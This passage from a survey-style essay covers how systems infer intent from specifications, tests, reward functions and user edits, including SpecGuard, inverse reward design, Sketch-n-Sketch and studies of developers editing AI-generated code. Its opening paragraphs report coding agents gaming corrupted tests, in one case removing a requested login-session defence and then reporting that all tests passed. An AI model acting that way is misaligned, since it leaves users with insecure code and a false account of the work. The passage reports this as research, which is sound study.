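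A small part of the passes counted as cheating may still be legitimate. The researchers checked that each altered test failed on the original correct fix, but this doesn't prove that the test contradicted the description. If the description never mentioned the tested behaviour, an agent could follow the altered test without contradicting the user. The SWE-bench tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset, but OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some of its tests are too narrow and others too wide.

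Later models vary widely. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of SWE-bench tasks altered in a similar way. In one harmful case, the task explicitly requested a defence against hijacked login sessions, but an agent removed it because a corrupted test required its removal. The agent then reported that all the tests passed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) instead measures what share of apparent passes on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, broke the rules. This was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73% for Claude Fable 5, but 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but the second suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour from one model to the next.

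A user's mistaken claim causes a related problem. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and coding tools. In some tests, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the claim in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, which Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did.

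Tests can also be wrong by accident. In a case from *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), an automatically generated test typed into a web page before the page had finished loading, faster than a real user would, and the text disappeared. The agent bypassed the page's normal handling of typing to make the test pass, even though the fault was in the test's timing.

SpecGuard, Biyani and Dvijotham's system, looks for such conflicts before an agent starts work. One model turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another turns the tests into formal conditions. Lean, a proof checker, then verifies whether the two conflict. If they do, and both translations are faithful, no program can satisfy both the description and the tests. In an audit of 60 of these proofs of conflict, 52 rested on faithful translations.

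Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51% of the altered SWE-bench tasks. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8%, compared with 40% when the same model judged the task without SpecGuard. Part of the difference is that SpecGuard reached no conclusion in 35% of cases, while the model alone always gave a verdict. SpecGuard also raised more false alarms on unaltered tasks, 6% against 2%. It found nine of the 22 real conflicts that the researchers collected from recent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

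A proof that the description and the tests conflict doesn't show which is wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham assume that the description is right, as Zhong and colleagues do. That assumption holds in their experiments because they altered only the tests. In ordinary work, though, a developer might have changed the requirement, updated the test and forgotten to update the description.

### What a reward function leaves out

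An omission is harder to detect because it may not contradict anything. Reward functions, like tests, can be incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises grass. She doesn't think about lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through any it meets.

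Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wanted in the situations she had in mind. Let *s* be the stated reward function, *r* a possible true one, and *M* the environment she designed it for. They assume that

P(s | r, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average reward, measured by r, that a robot following s would earn in M, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she really wants in M. The number β (beta) sets how good the system assumes she is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives

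P(r | s, M) ∝ exp(β × V) / Z(r) × P(r)

Z(r) is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the reward functions Alice could have written. Without it, a possible true reward function that scored every route highly would look probable no matter what she wrote.

In the simplest version, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of the amounts of each kind of ground it crosses. No route in M crosses lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. V and Z(r) are therefore the same whether the true weight is −10, 0 or +10, and Alice's reward function can't change the relative probabilities of those weights. The system learns only how she trades grass against distance. Even if she had explicitly given lava a weight of zero, that would not be evidence that lava was safe.

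Knowing that the weight is uncertain isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight steps. If the three weights are equally probable, the routes compare as follows:

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
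|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 16 | 26 | 16 | 6 |
| Detour | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that maximised the average would drive through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things Alice would have liked, such as a pot of gold.

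The experiments used simulated grid worlds with no lava in the training map and about 5% lava in the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward function used a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The cautious robot did worse because its inference was harder: it had to find a reward based on the raw readings that would explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels.

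In another test, the same approach handled a reward function that worked only by coincidence. Two sensors always gave matching readings during training, and the stated reward relied on one of them. On the test map, their readings differed for some squares. Alice could equally well have relied on the other sensor, so the robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

The shopkeeper's gift cards are like the lava. The shopkeeper had ordinary orders in mind, so the description is good evidence of how to price those but weak evidence of how to price gift cards, even though "orders over 50" literally includes them. A cautious program would leave gift cards for the shopkeeper to price instead of applying the discount.

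### Did the designer choose well?

All of this assumes that Alice chose a nearly optimal reward function for the environment she had in mind. The parameter β sets how strongly the system assumes this. If one reward function would earn her a point more than another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to write it when β is 1 and about 148 times as likely when β is 5. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and the system can learn nothing from what she writes.

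A high β is risky if Alice made a mistake about the ground she did consider. Suppose she mistyped the penalty for grass, and the robot took long detours around every lawn. The system would infer that she strongly disliked grass, because it assumes she would otherwise have noticed the problem. A low β would protect against this mistake but also make the system less confident about the parts she got right.

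The assumption is much easier to defend if Alice watched the robot in the training environment and adjusted the reward until it behaved well than if she wrote the reward function once and never tried it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the designer, so their experiments don't show how close real people come to choosing optimally. They also note that their model doesn't account for systematic mistakes, such as always underestimating how much delay matters.

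Interpreting a reward function this way also requires knowing which situations Alice considered. If she did think about lava and gave it no penalty because the robot is heatproof, a robot that assumes she never considered it will take pointless detours. It is worse for the robot to assume she considered lava when she didn't, because it will then treat the missing penalty as permission to cross. The system therefore needs some record of the cases its designer tested or had in mind, but people seldom write these down.

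*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward function for each training environment, rather than one that works in all of them. The system then infers a single true reward from the whole set. Designing for one environment at a time is easier, and the method records which environment each reward function was written for. But the inference assumes that the designer's errors are independent. If Alice misjudges the penalty for grass in the same way every time, ten reward functions will make the system more confident in her mistake.

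## If a user edits the output, what should change in the source that produced it?

Correcting a result is often easier than correcting the specification behind it. Someone who can't find the fault in a program that draws a picture can still drag a misplaced shape to the right spot. But the program still contains the old instructions, so running it again will undo the edit. The same happens when someone edits a document produced from a template or code produced by a model. To keep the edit, a system has to find a change to the source that would produce the edited output, and there is usually more than one.

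### Three boxes and one drag

Suppose a program draws three boxes in a row and calculates the position of each one's left edge as

position = start + index × spacing

The index counts the boxes from zero. With a start of 50 and a spacing of 30, the boxes are at 50, 80 and 110. The user drags the third box to 155.

| What the user may have meant | Change to the program | First box | Second box | Third box |
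|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the row | Start becomes 95 | 95 | 125 | 155 |
| Spread the row out | Spacing becomes 52.5 | 50 | 102.5 | 155 |
| Move only this box | New special case for the third box | 50 | 80 | 155 |

The special case changes the drawing least, because the other two boxes stay where they are. But it changes the program most, because it needs new code, while the other two repairs each change one number. So choosing the smallest change leads to a different repair depending on whether you measure the change in the drawing or in the program.

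The special case is also ambiguous. The program could fix the third box at 155 or add 45 to its usual position. Both versions produce the same drawing for now, but if the user later sets the spacing to 40, the third box will stay at 155 in the first version and move to 175 in the second.

### Sketch-n-Sketch

*Programmatic and Direct Manipulation, Together at Last* (Chugh, Hempel and colleagues, 2015) describes Sketch-n-Sketch, an editor that updates a program while the user drags shapes in the drawing the program produces. The paper's main example places twelve boxes along a wave, with the same start and spacing as above.

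As the program runs, Sketch-n-Sketch attaches a *trace* to each number in the output, recording how the program calculated it from constants in the code. The third box has the trace

110 = start + (1 + 1 + 0) × spacing

where the 0 and the 1s come from a library function that counts the boxes. Dragging the box replaces 110 with 155. The new equation is a hard constraint, because the user asked for it. The equations for the other boxes are soft constraints, which the updated program should satisfy if possible.

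Sketch-n-Sketch changes only numbers already in the program, and only one for each coordinate. Four changes would solve the equation: a start of 95, a spacing of 52.5, counting from 1.5 instead of 0, or counting in steps of 1.75 instead of 1. Changing how the program counts would also change how many boxes it draws. In the three-box program, steps of 1.75 give only the indexes 0 and 1.75, because the next index would exceed the limit of 2, so the box the user dragged would disappear. Sketch-n-Sketch avoids this by freezing every number in its library. Users can also freeze numbers in their own code.

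That leaves the start and the spacing. Asking the user to choose would interrupt the drag, so Sketch-n-Sketch assigns each box a number to control beforehand, distributing the numbers as evenly as it can. If the boxes move only sideways, the first and third boxes control the start, and the second controls the spacing. Dragging the third box to 155 therefore moves the whole row. A user who wanted wider spacing could drag the second box to 102.5 instead. Before the user starts dragging, the editor highlights the number that will change.

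This method works without estimating which result the user probably wants, because the user can see the effect immediately and try another box. The ambiguity is common. In 68 test programs, Chugh and colleagues counted 14,106 parts of shapes that a user might drag. For 59% of them, more than one choice of numbers could account for the drag, with an average of 3.8 choices. Another 34% had exactly one choice, and 7% had none.

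Sketch-n-Sketch's automatic choice of which number to change can have strange effects. In a drawing of a Ferris wheel with five spokes, dragging certain passenger cars changed the number of spokes to about 0.3. Chugh and colleagues undid the change, froze the number and added a slider to control it. They also wanted one car to be a different colour, but Sketch-n-Sketch can't add a new condition to a program, so they edited the code by hand. For the same reason, it can't move only the third box in a row.

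Later work allows more kinds of edits. *Bidirectional Evaluation with Direct Manipulation* (2018) adds a way to run programs "in reverse", using the differences between the old and new output to repair the program. This works for programs in a general-purpose language, including ones that produce web pages. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) combines direct edits with instructions in words, for programs that draw interactive maps. In principle, a user of such a system could drag a box and also say whether the other boxes should move with it.

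### Correcting a value while the program runs

An edit to the final output doesn't show where the program went wrong. *Program Repair via Direct State Manipulation* (Hu, Evavold and colleagues, 2018) presents JDIAL, a tool that lets the user correct an earlier value instead. JDIAL shows a Java program's run step by step. When the user finds a step where a variable has the wrong value and changes it, JDIAL looks for a similar program that would produce the corrected value.

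In their example, a student's program should return the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. For 9, 5, 4 it should return 5, but it returns 1 because its loop skips the first number. Qlose, the repair tool that measures distance in both text and behaviour, is given only the correct answer. It changes the last calculation from `max - min` to `max - min + 4`, which passes the test but also adds 4 to every other answer.

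With JDIAL, the student stops the program inside the loop, sees that `max` is 5, and changes it to 9. Adding 4 at the end no longer works as a repair, because `max` would still be wrong inside the loop. JDIAL correctly changes the loop to start at `i = 0` instead of `i = 1`.

Formally, a direct manipulation consists of the program's input, a step in its run, and new values for one or more variables at that step. A repaired program satisfies the manipulation if, on the same input, it reaches the same line with those values, even if on a different pass through the loop. For example, a correct program that read the list backwards would reach the line with `max` at 9 on its second pass, so JDIAL also searches for the right pass.

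Many programs can satisfy one corrected value. JDIAL chooses the one with the lowest cost:

cost = distance in text + distance in behaviour

The distance in text is the total change the repair makes to the numbers in the program's expressions, counting an added or removed variable as 1. The distance in behaviour compares the two runs step by step, up to the corrected value. It counts each difference in the line reached or in a variable's value, plus any difference in length. It ignores the variable that the user corrected, since the old values of that variable were probably wrong. In the example, the distance in text is 1, because a 1 becomes a 0. The distance in behaviour is 3, because `i` differs at three steps, so the total is 4.

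Hu and colleagues compared JDIAL with Qlose on 17 small Java programs, each with five failing inputs. For each input, JDIAL received one corrected value and Qlose received the correct final answer. They then gave both tools one more test.

| Evidence | Correct repairs by JDIAL | Correct repairs by Qlose |
|---|---|---|
| One failing input | 56 of 85 (66%) | 0 of 85 |
| One failing input and another test | 64 of 85 (75%) | 49 of 85 (58%) |

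JDIAL did better with one corrected value than Qlose did with two tests. However, the researchers made the corrections themselves, at the first step where a variable was wrong, and a student might not find that step. When they moved successful corrections one step later, JDIAL produced a wrong repair in 80% of cases. With an extra test, it found the right repair in 80% of cases even when the correction came five steps late. The programs were very small, and JDIAL ran out of memory on the two largest unless it was limited to changing one line.

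Editing an earlier value could also narrow down what the user meant for the boxes. Suppose the program stores index × spacing as a separate value before adding the start. For the third box, this value is 60. If the user changes it to 105, the box still moves to 155, but a new start can no longer explain the edit. The user could still mean either a wider spacing or an exception for that box.

### Rules for keeping two artefacts consistent

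A *bidirectional transformation* keeps two related artefacts consistent when someone changes either one. Researchers have proposed laws that a well-behaved transformation should follow. *On principles of Least Change and Least Surprise for bidirectional transformations* (Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues) defines four such laws that apply to the boxes.

Let *b* be the position the user wants for the third box, and let *p* be the program's start and spacing. The two are consistent if start + 2 × spacing = b. Let restore(b, p) be the new start and spacing the system chooses.

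| Law | Definition | What it means for the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | restore(b, p) is consistent with b | The new program draws the third box where the user put it |
| Hippocraticness | If p is consistent with b, restore(b, p) = p | If the box is already in the right place, the program stays the same |
| Undoability | If p is consistent with b, restore(b, restore(b′, p)) = p | Dragging the box away and back restores the original program |
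| History ignorance | restore(b, restore(b′, p)) = restore(b, p) for any p | Stopping at another position on the way makes no difference |

A system can follow all four laws by always changing the start or by always changing the spacing, so the laws don't determine which the user wants. They do rule out some bad behaviour, such as changing the start on one drag and the spacing on the next. Dragging the third box to 155 and back to 110 would then leave a start of 95 and a spacing of 7.5, with the boxes bunched together at 95, 102.5 and 110.

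The source and the output may also contain different information. For example, a drawing doesn't show the comments in the program that produced it, and updating the program to match an edited drawing shouldn't delete them. *KBX* (2024) explains *symmetric lenses*, a version of the theory in which either side can lack information that the other has. The transformation stores the missing information separately and can restore it later.

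*What do Users Expect of Bidirectional Transformations?* (Wohlrab, Anjorin and Shankar Mishra, 2020) reports a survey of 65 computer science students about the properties they expected such transformations to have. The students answered abstract questions before and after using a kitchen planner that kept a floor grid and a view of the furniture consistent. After using the planner, 72% of one group expected to be able to undo an update and 28% didn't. In the other group, 52% expected this, 20% didn't, and the rest gave no usable answer.

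Before using the planner, most students in both groups also accepted that an edit might have several valid results. Afterwards, the first group was evenly split, while most of the second still accepted this. Most students expected every edit to have at least one valid result, even though the planner rejected some edits. Their answers suggest that undo matters more to users than a guarantee of a single result, but the questions were abstract and the students were not working on anything of their own.

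### The case for least change, and some surprises

Since the basic laws allow so many updates, some researchers want a further rule. In an unpublished 1998 paper, Lambert Meertens proposed that a system restoring consistency "should change no more than is needed to restore the constraint". *Composing Least-change Lenses* argues for such a principle because users can't otherwise predict which update a system will choose, which may discourage them from using it. *A Generic Scheme and Properties of Bidirectional Transformations* (2013) points out that least change also includes hippocraticness, the requirement to change nothing when the data is already consistent, provided that doing nothing counts as the one smallest change.

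It is hard to decide what counts as a small change. For the boxes, if we add up the changes to the two numbers, changing the spacing by 22.5 gives a smaller total than changing the start by 45. If we add the squares of the changes instead, the smallest total comes from a start of 59 and a spacing of 48, which puts the boxes at 59, 107 and 155 and probably isn't what anyone meant.

Measuring movement in the drawing doesn't settle which number to change either. With three boxes, changing the spacing moves the other two by a total of 22.5, while changing the start moves them by 90. With twelve boxes, changing the spacing moves the other eleven by a total of 1,440, including 247.5 for the last box, while changing the start moves them by only 495. So the smaller change to the program's numbers can cause a much larger change to the drawing, which might well surprise a user who dragged one box by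 45.

Cheney and colleagues give an example from software design in which making the smallest change to the source would defeat the purpose of an edit. A design model marks some classes as "persistent", and each marked class must have tests that match its operations. If a developer changes a number type from `int` to `long` throughout the tests for one class, they probably expect the same change in the model. But removing the "persistent" mark would probably take fewer edits, and it would also restore consistency because the class would then need no tests. This is similar to how early program repair tools made tests pass by deleting code.

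The size of a change can also depend on what the artefact represents. In another of their examples, the second of two pots holds a pebble, and consistency requires one in the first. Adding a new pebble changes only one pot, while moving the existing pebble changes both, but moving it is still the smaller change if creating a pebble counts as a bigger step.

Even with an agreed measure, the smallest change can be hard to find. Cheney and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the artefacts grow. Macedo and Cunha, in *Least-change bidirectional model transformation with QVT-R and ATL*, built a tool that searches for the nearest consistent model. According to Cheney and colleagues, the tool offers the user every candidate at the smallest distance but needs too much computing power for anything beyond toy examples.

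Cheney and colleagues conclude that the definition of consistency can't determine the best repair by itself, and that the developer of a transformation should also specify how to restore consistency. They suggest aiming for "least surprise" instead, where a small edit on one side causes only a reasonably small change on the other. One way to express this is

change in the result ≤ C × (change in the edit)^α

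where C and α are constants that set how much change is acceptable. If the third box controls the start, each box moves exactly as far as the user drags, so the condition holds with both constants equal to 1. If it controls the spacing in a row of twelve, the last box moves 5.5 times as far as the user drags, so C has to be larger.

Such a limit won't hold everywhere. Adding one "persistent" mark, for example, could require a long list of new tests. Cheney and colleagues therefore propose dividing the possible artefacts into regions where updates behave predictably, and warning the user when an edit moves an artefact out of its region. In the software design example, each region would contain the models with the same set of marked classes. Within a region, the system can't remove a mark to avoid updating the class, so Cheney and colleagues expect least change to work well there. The principle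 seems most defensible when it is used to choose the smallest repair after excluding those that defeat the purpose of the edit.

### Completing an unfinished edit

Undoing an edit is often the smallest way to remove an inconsistency, but it also discards what the user just did. *A History-based Approach for Model Repair Recommendations in Software Engineering* (Ohrndorf, 2023) assumes that many inconsistencies come from larger changes that someone started but didn't finish. The repair tool ReVision searches the model's history for the unfinished change and suggests how to complete it.

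For example, in a model of a video-on-demand system, a class diagram lists each part's operations, and a sequence diagram shows the messages the parts send one another. A developer moves the operation `disconnect()` from the class Video to the class Server, but the sequence diagram still shows the "disconnect" message going to a video. Moving the operation back would fix this but undo the developer's work. ReVision also suggests three ways to complete the change: send the message to a server, replace it with an operation that Video still has, or delete it.

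To find these suggestions, ReVision uses a catalogue of complete edits that keep a model consistent. It finds the version where the inconsistency first appeared and compares it with the version before. If the changes match part of a complete edit, the remaining part is a possible repair. ReVision keeps a suggestion only if the earlier changes helped cause the inconsistency and the remaining ones would help resolve it. Among suggestions that complete the same earlier changes, ReVision ranks those that need fewer further changes higher.

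Past edits could help with the boxes too. Suppose the user had already moved the second box from 80 to 102.5 as an exception and then dragged the third to 155. The boxes would be evenly spaced again, 52.5 apart, which would suggest that the user was spreading out the row by hand. Chugh and colleagues mention using past edits as a possible extension of Sketch-n-Sketch.

Ohrndorf tested ReVision on the histories of 28 models from open-source Eclipse projects. The histories contained 638 inconsistencies that developers had later resolved, so the researchers could compare each suggestion with what the developers did. ReVision made at least one suggestion for 596 of them. Nearly all of the other 42 were badly formed text, such as invalid names, which ReVision wasn't designed to repair.

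For 553 inconsistencies, one of the repairs matched the developers' later change. Of these matching repairs, 510 completed the earlier edit and 43 undid it. ReVision ranked the matching repair first in 94.9% of cases. Eight edits missing from the catalogue accounted for 38 of the 44 failures to match.

These results support the idea that developers usually finish an edit rather than abandon it, but 510 of the 638 inconsistencies came from one project, UML2. Across all projects, 469 of the 638 broke the same rule about generic types. In UML2, 96% of the matching repairs completed an edit. In the other projects combined, only 72% did (59 of 82), and the remaining 23 undid the edit. A tool that always completed the edit would have been wrong in those 23 cases.

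The comparison also shows only that ReVision suggested what developers eventually did, not that they would have picked it from a list. *Change oriented repair propagation* (2022) describes another approach, which helps engineers choose a repair by showing which ones may conflict with changes they have already made.

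## How well do language models infer intent from edits to AI-generated code?

When an AI model's code is wrong, a developer can describe the change they want, edit the code by hand or discard it. An edit shows what the developer changed but not why. Sketch-n-Sketch used equations to connect each edit of a drawing to the program that produced it. A language model has no such equations, so when a developer changes one line, it has to predict how the rest of the code should change.

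### Editing by hand or asking again

*Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a month of logs from Transform Code, a tool in Google's internal code editor. A developer selects some code, types a short instruction such as "simplify this", and accepts or rejects the change the model proposes. The table shows what developers did next.

| Next action | After rejecting the change | After accepting it |
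|---|---|---|
| Type | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| Delete | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Prompt again | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Paste | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Cut | 3.1% | 5.1% |

Developers edited by hand (typing, deleting, pasting or cutting) in 66% of cases after rejecting a change and 73% after accepting one. These figures exclude cases where the developer did nothing more in the same part of the code within 10 minutes, so they don't show that 73% of all accepted changes needed correcting. Some of the edits may also have been the start of the next task.

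Developers who prompted again put little effort into rewording their requests. About 7% of some 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt word for word, and most rewordings were small. The code developers wanted often contained information that their prompts lacked. For 72 unsatisfactory requests, Nam and colleagues gave a model the desired code, taken from feedback or from the file half an hour later, and had it rewrite the prompt. With the new prompt, Transform Code reproduced the developer's version in 43 cases (60%). Without the desired code, the model's rewrites helped with only about 27% of a separate set of 33 requests. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model given the desired code can describe it in the prompt.

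Coding agents write more code at a time, and people throw much of it away. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their agents' logs along with their code. In the September 2026 version of the data, 59.4% of the agents' code survived into a *commit*, a saved version of the project. People deleted 29.8%, and the agents replaced 8.1% themselves, typically after the user had objected. People overwrote the rest, less than 3%, by hand.

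The survival rate was 44.3% in the April version, but the later version covers over three times as many projects and a wider mix of agents, so the rise may not mean that the agents improved. Both figures are probably too high, because the data exclude sessions whose output the user abandoned completely. Users of one agent, Claude Code, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts. People therefore seem to correct agents mostly in words, which makes hand edits scarcer evidence.

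### What developers did with code they had accepted

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed pieces of AI-written code through successive edits. Their dataset, DECODE, has 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers. The code is in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript and came from an extension to the code editor VS Code that offered completions from 20 models.

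The extension saved a developer's file whenever they paused for a second. For each completion, Liang and colleagues searched the developer's files for later versions of the one containing it, skipping versions saved within 10 seconds of the last. They compared successive versions line by line to follow the completion even when the code around it changed. They then dropped versions that no longer resembled the original completion, unless the developer had removed it entirely. In 125 pairs they checked by hand, the method had found 94.7% of the edits. However, the resemblance filter probably excludes some of the heaviest rewrites.

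The researchers identified four kinds of edit by reading a sample, then had GPT-5 mini label the rest. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of 120 pairs.

| Kind of edit | Share of saved versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | Replacing a loop with a condition |
| Improving its quality | 14% | Adding the bracket missing from `quick_sort(right` |
| Customising it | 10% | Changing the variable `output` to `output_list` |
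| Removing it | 9% | Deleting the lines that label a chart |

The shares add up to 89%. The paper doesn't explain the rest, but the model could also label lines as unchanged.

Developers accepted every completion in DECODE but abandoned 31% of them within the first 15 minutes. Removing the completion accounted for 21% of first edits. Most completions ended up either almost intact or gone, and in 36% of cases the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers expect AI-generated code to be usable almost at once and won't spend long adapting it. A model that could make the remaining changes after one small edit might save some of the code that developers now delete.

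### Predicting the final code from one edit

Liang and colleagues tested models by giving them the AI's completion, the surrounding code and the developer's first edit, and asking them to predict the developer's final version of the completion.

DECODE has no tests for its code, so the researchers could measure only how closely predictions on real edits resembled the developer's text. They judged correctness on 15 small Python problems they wrote themselves, five for each kind of edit except removal. An answer scored 0 if it undid the developer's edit, 1 if it kept the edit but added nothing, 2 if it was partly correct and 3 if fully correct. They report average scores rescaled to a maximum of 1.

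Five large general-purpose models, which Liang and colleagues call frontier models, saw three examples of the task in their prompts. Six much smaller models were *fine-tuned*: the researchers trained them further on DECODE's real edits. The best scores in each group were:

| Model | Type | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Frontier | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Frontier | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.53 |
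| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Fine-tuned | 0.51 |

If the researchers divided the points by three, a system that always kept the edit and added nothing would score 0.33. The fine-tuned models did not score far above that.

The frontier models' most common mistake, accounting for 71% of their errors, was to undo the developer's edit. They restored something close to the original completion, even though the edit showed that the developer wanted something else.

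### A comment that had only just begun

In one of the 15 problems, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. It has one loop inside another, so that it compares every number with every other. The developer has added a single character, the `#` that begins a comment in Python:

`for idx2, elem2 in enumerate(numbers):`
`#`
`if idx != idx2:`

The condition on the last line stops the function from comparing a number with itself, and the developer evidently wants to explain this in a comment. A fine-tuned model completed the comment as "Don't compare with yourself" and changed nothing else. DeepSeek-V3.2 deleted the `#` and rewrote the inner loop to compare each pair of numbers only once.

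DeepSeek's version gives the same answers as the original with about half the comparisons, so no ordinary test would reveal a problem. Its only fault is that it misreads the edit. Someone who wanted a faster loop had no reason to type `#` above that condition, so the likelihood of the edit under this reading is close to zero. The model produced code that is plausible in general but doesn't fit the edit. Codex-Edit similarly added a subtraction to a spreadsheet formula when the writer had given no sign of wanting one.

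Unfinished edits seem to be especially hard. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 12 errors between them. In eight, the model reverted an edit that had left the code incomplete. A lone `#` or half a line of code looks like a mistake if the model doesn't account for the developer still typing. In the other four, the code looked more complete, and the models failed to continue the edit.

The researchers' instructions may have made this worse. The prompt included the instruction "Preserve semantics; make the minimal necessary edits". Semantics here means what the code does, and more than half the edits in DECODE change that, so a model that followed this instruction might restore the old behaviour. The prompt also described the completion as code "inserted by the user", so models had no indication that the edit corrected an AI's work. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because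 DeepSeek's new loop was not a minimal edit.

A similar problem occurs outside code. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets people correct the steps in a model's written reasoning about science and mathematics questions. In preliminary trials, a model given the corrected text could still repeat its old mistakes because the new input was so similar to the original. The method therefore puts the user's edit in bold and removes most of the text after it before asking the model to continue.

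### Keeping the edit and stopping there

Fine-tuned models changed fewer lines unnecessarily, but they also tended to leave alone any code the developer had touched. In 26% of their errors, they returned the code exactly as it stood after the developer's edit. For the comment, that would mean returning a bare `#`.

Liang and colleagues describe failing to go beyond the user's edit as trusting the edit too much, but this accounted for only six of the 28 errors that the paper breaks down for the two best fine-tuned models. Another six were reversions of the edit, and 16 were attempts to continue from it that produced incorrect code. These small models often couldn't write the right code even when they kept the edit. Fine-tuning also helped least with the most common kind of edit, which changes what the code does. The researchers didn't fine-tune a frontier model, so it's unclear whether the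 same training would keep a stronger model from reverting edits without making it stop at the edit too often.

These scores are only a rough guide. The test has 15 problems worth up to three points each, so one point moves a model's average by about 0.02, which is the entire difference between the two leading models. The gap between the frontier and fine-tuned models is larger, around eight points out of 45, but another 15 problems could easily change its size. The researchers adapted the problems from HumanEval, a public set that many models have probably seen in training, and a familiar solution may be harder to abandon. Stronger models have also come out since.

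The real edits are far more numerous but harder to interpret. The researchers treat the final code as what the developer meant by the first edit, but the developer may have changed their mind in between. On average, edits to fix the code's quality came 28 minutes after acceptance and edits to change what it did came after 59 minutes, by which time many developers had probably started on something new. Liang and colleagues reduced this problem by using only versions from the first 10 minutes for this task. They also left out completions that ended in deletion, so the task didn't test whether models could recognise that a developer was about to give up.

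### From learned patterns to next-edit suggestion

Predicting the final code from one edit is difficult. Code editors attempt a smaller task called *next-edit suggestion*, in which they predict only the developer's next change and let the developer accept it with a keystroke. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as inferring what a developer intends from their recent actions, then predicting where the next edit will be and what it will contain.

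*Overwatch* (Zhang, Bajpai and colleagues, 2022), an early system, learned explicit patterns from recordings of 12 professional developers working in Microsoft's Visual Studio. For example, a developer who adds a property called `Id` to a class will often then add a parameter `id` to the constructor, the function that sets up a new object, followed by the line `Id = id;`. Overwatch groups edits of the same type, finds recurring sequences, and replaces the parts that differ with blanks. It also records how the blanks are related, for instance that the parameter has the property's name in lower case. Once a developer adds a property, the system can fill in the other two edits.

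But the same first edit can be followed by different edits. In another of the paper's examples, a developer adds a property called `Cost`, names the parameter `val` and stores its absolute value. A pattern general enough to cover both cases couldn't predict the parameter's name, so Overwatch needs the narrower pattern, which will sometimes be wrong.

On sessions recorded six months later, 78% of Overwatch's predictions matched code that the developer went on to write. To reach this accuracy, it often had to make no prediction, and it made only 36% as many correct predictions as it did with no accuracy threshold. A third of the 135 patterns it learned were noise, such as cutting and pasting a statement.

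Newer systems instead train a language model on editing histories, and their performance depends heavily on the kind of history used. GitHub said in November 2025 that it trained the first next-edit model for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, on finished changes that developers had submitted for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than one with no special training. Finished changes don't show the intermediate edits or the moments when a model should suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited, and a model trained on those sessions did better. The same gap in training data might help explain why frontier models undo half-typed edits, since most public code is also finished.

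Deciding when to make no edit is a large part of the task. In *NES*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that uses one model to predict where the next edit will be and another to write it. They had a language model judge whether each recorded edit followed from the ones before. When an edit didn't follow, the training data gave "no change" as the right answer. The table compares their trained models with the same small model before this training and with a much larger general one.

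| Model | Finds the next location | Stays put when it should | Writes the exact edit | Leaves code alone when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.6% | 1.9% | 8.5% | 36.6% |
| Claude 4 | 67.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 75.6% | 81.6% | 27.7% | 86.3% |

The trained model was only slightly better than Claude 4 at predicting edits, but far better at withholding suggestions. GitHub also made Copilot more selective. In its trials, the November 2025 model showed suggestions 24.5% less often than its predecessor, and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. If both are relative changes, developers accepted nearly as many suggestions as before while seeing about a quarter fewer. Some developers had asked for more suggestions and others for fewer, and GitHub hopes to learn each person's lasting preference from how they respond.

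More than 20,000 developers at Ant Group accepted 43% of suggested edits and 52% of suggested locations. But acceptance is weak evidence that a suggestion matched what a developer wanted, because the developers in DECODE soon abandoned many of the completions they had accepted.

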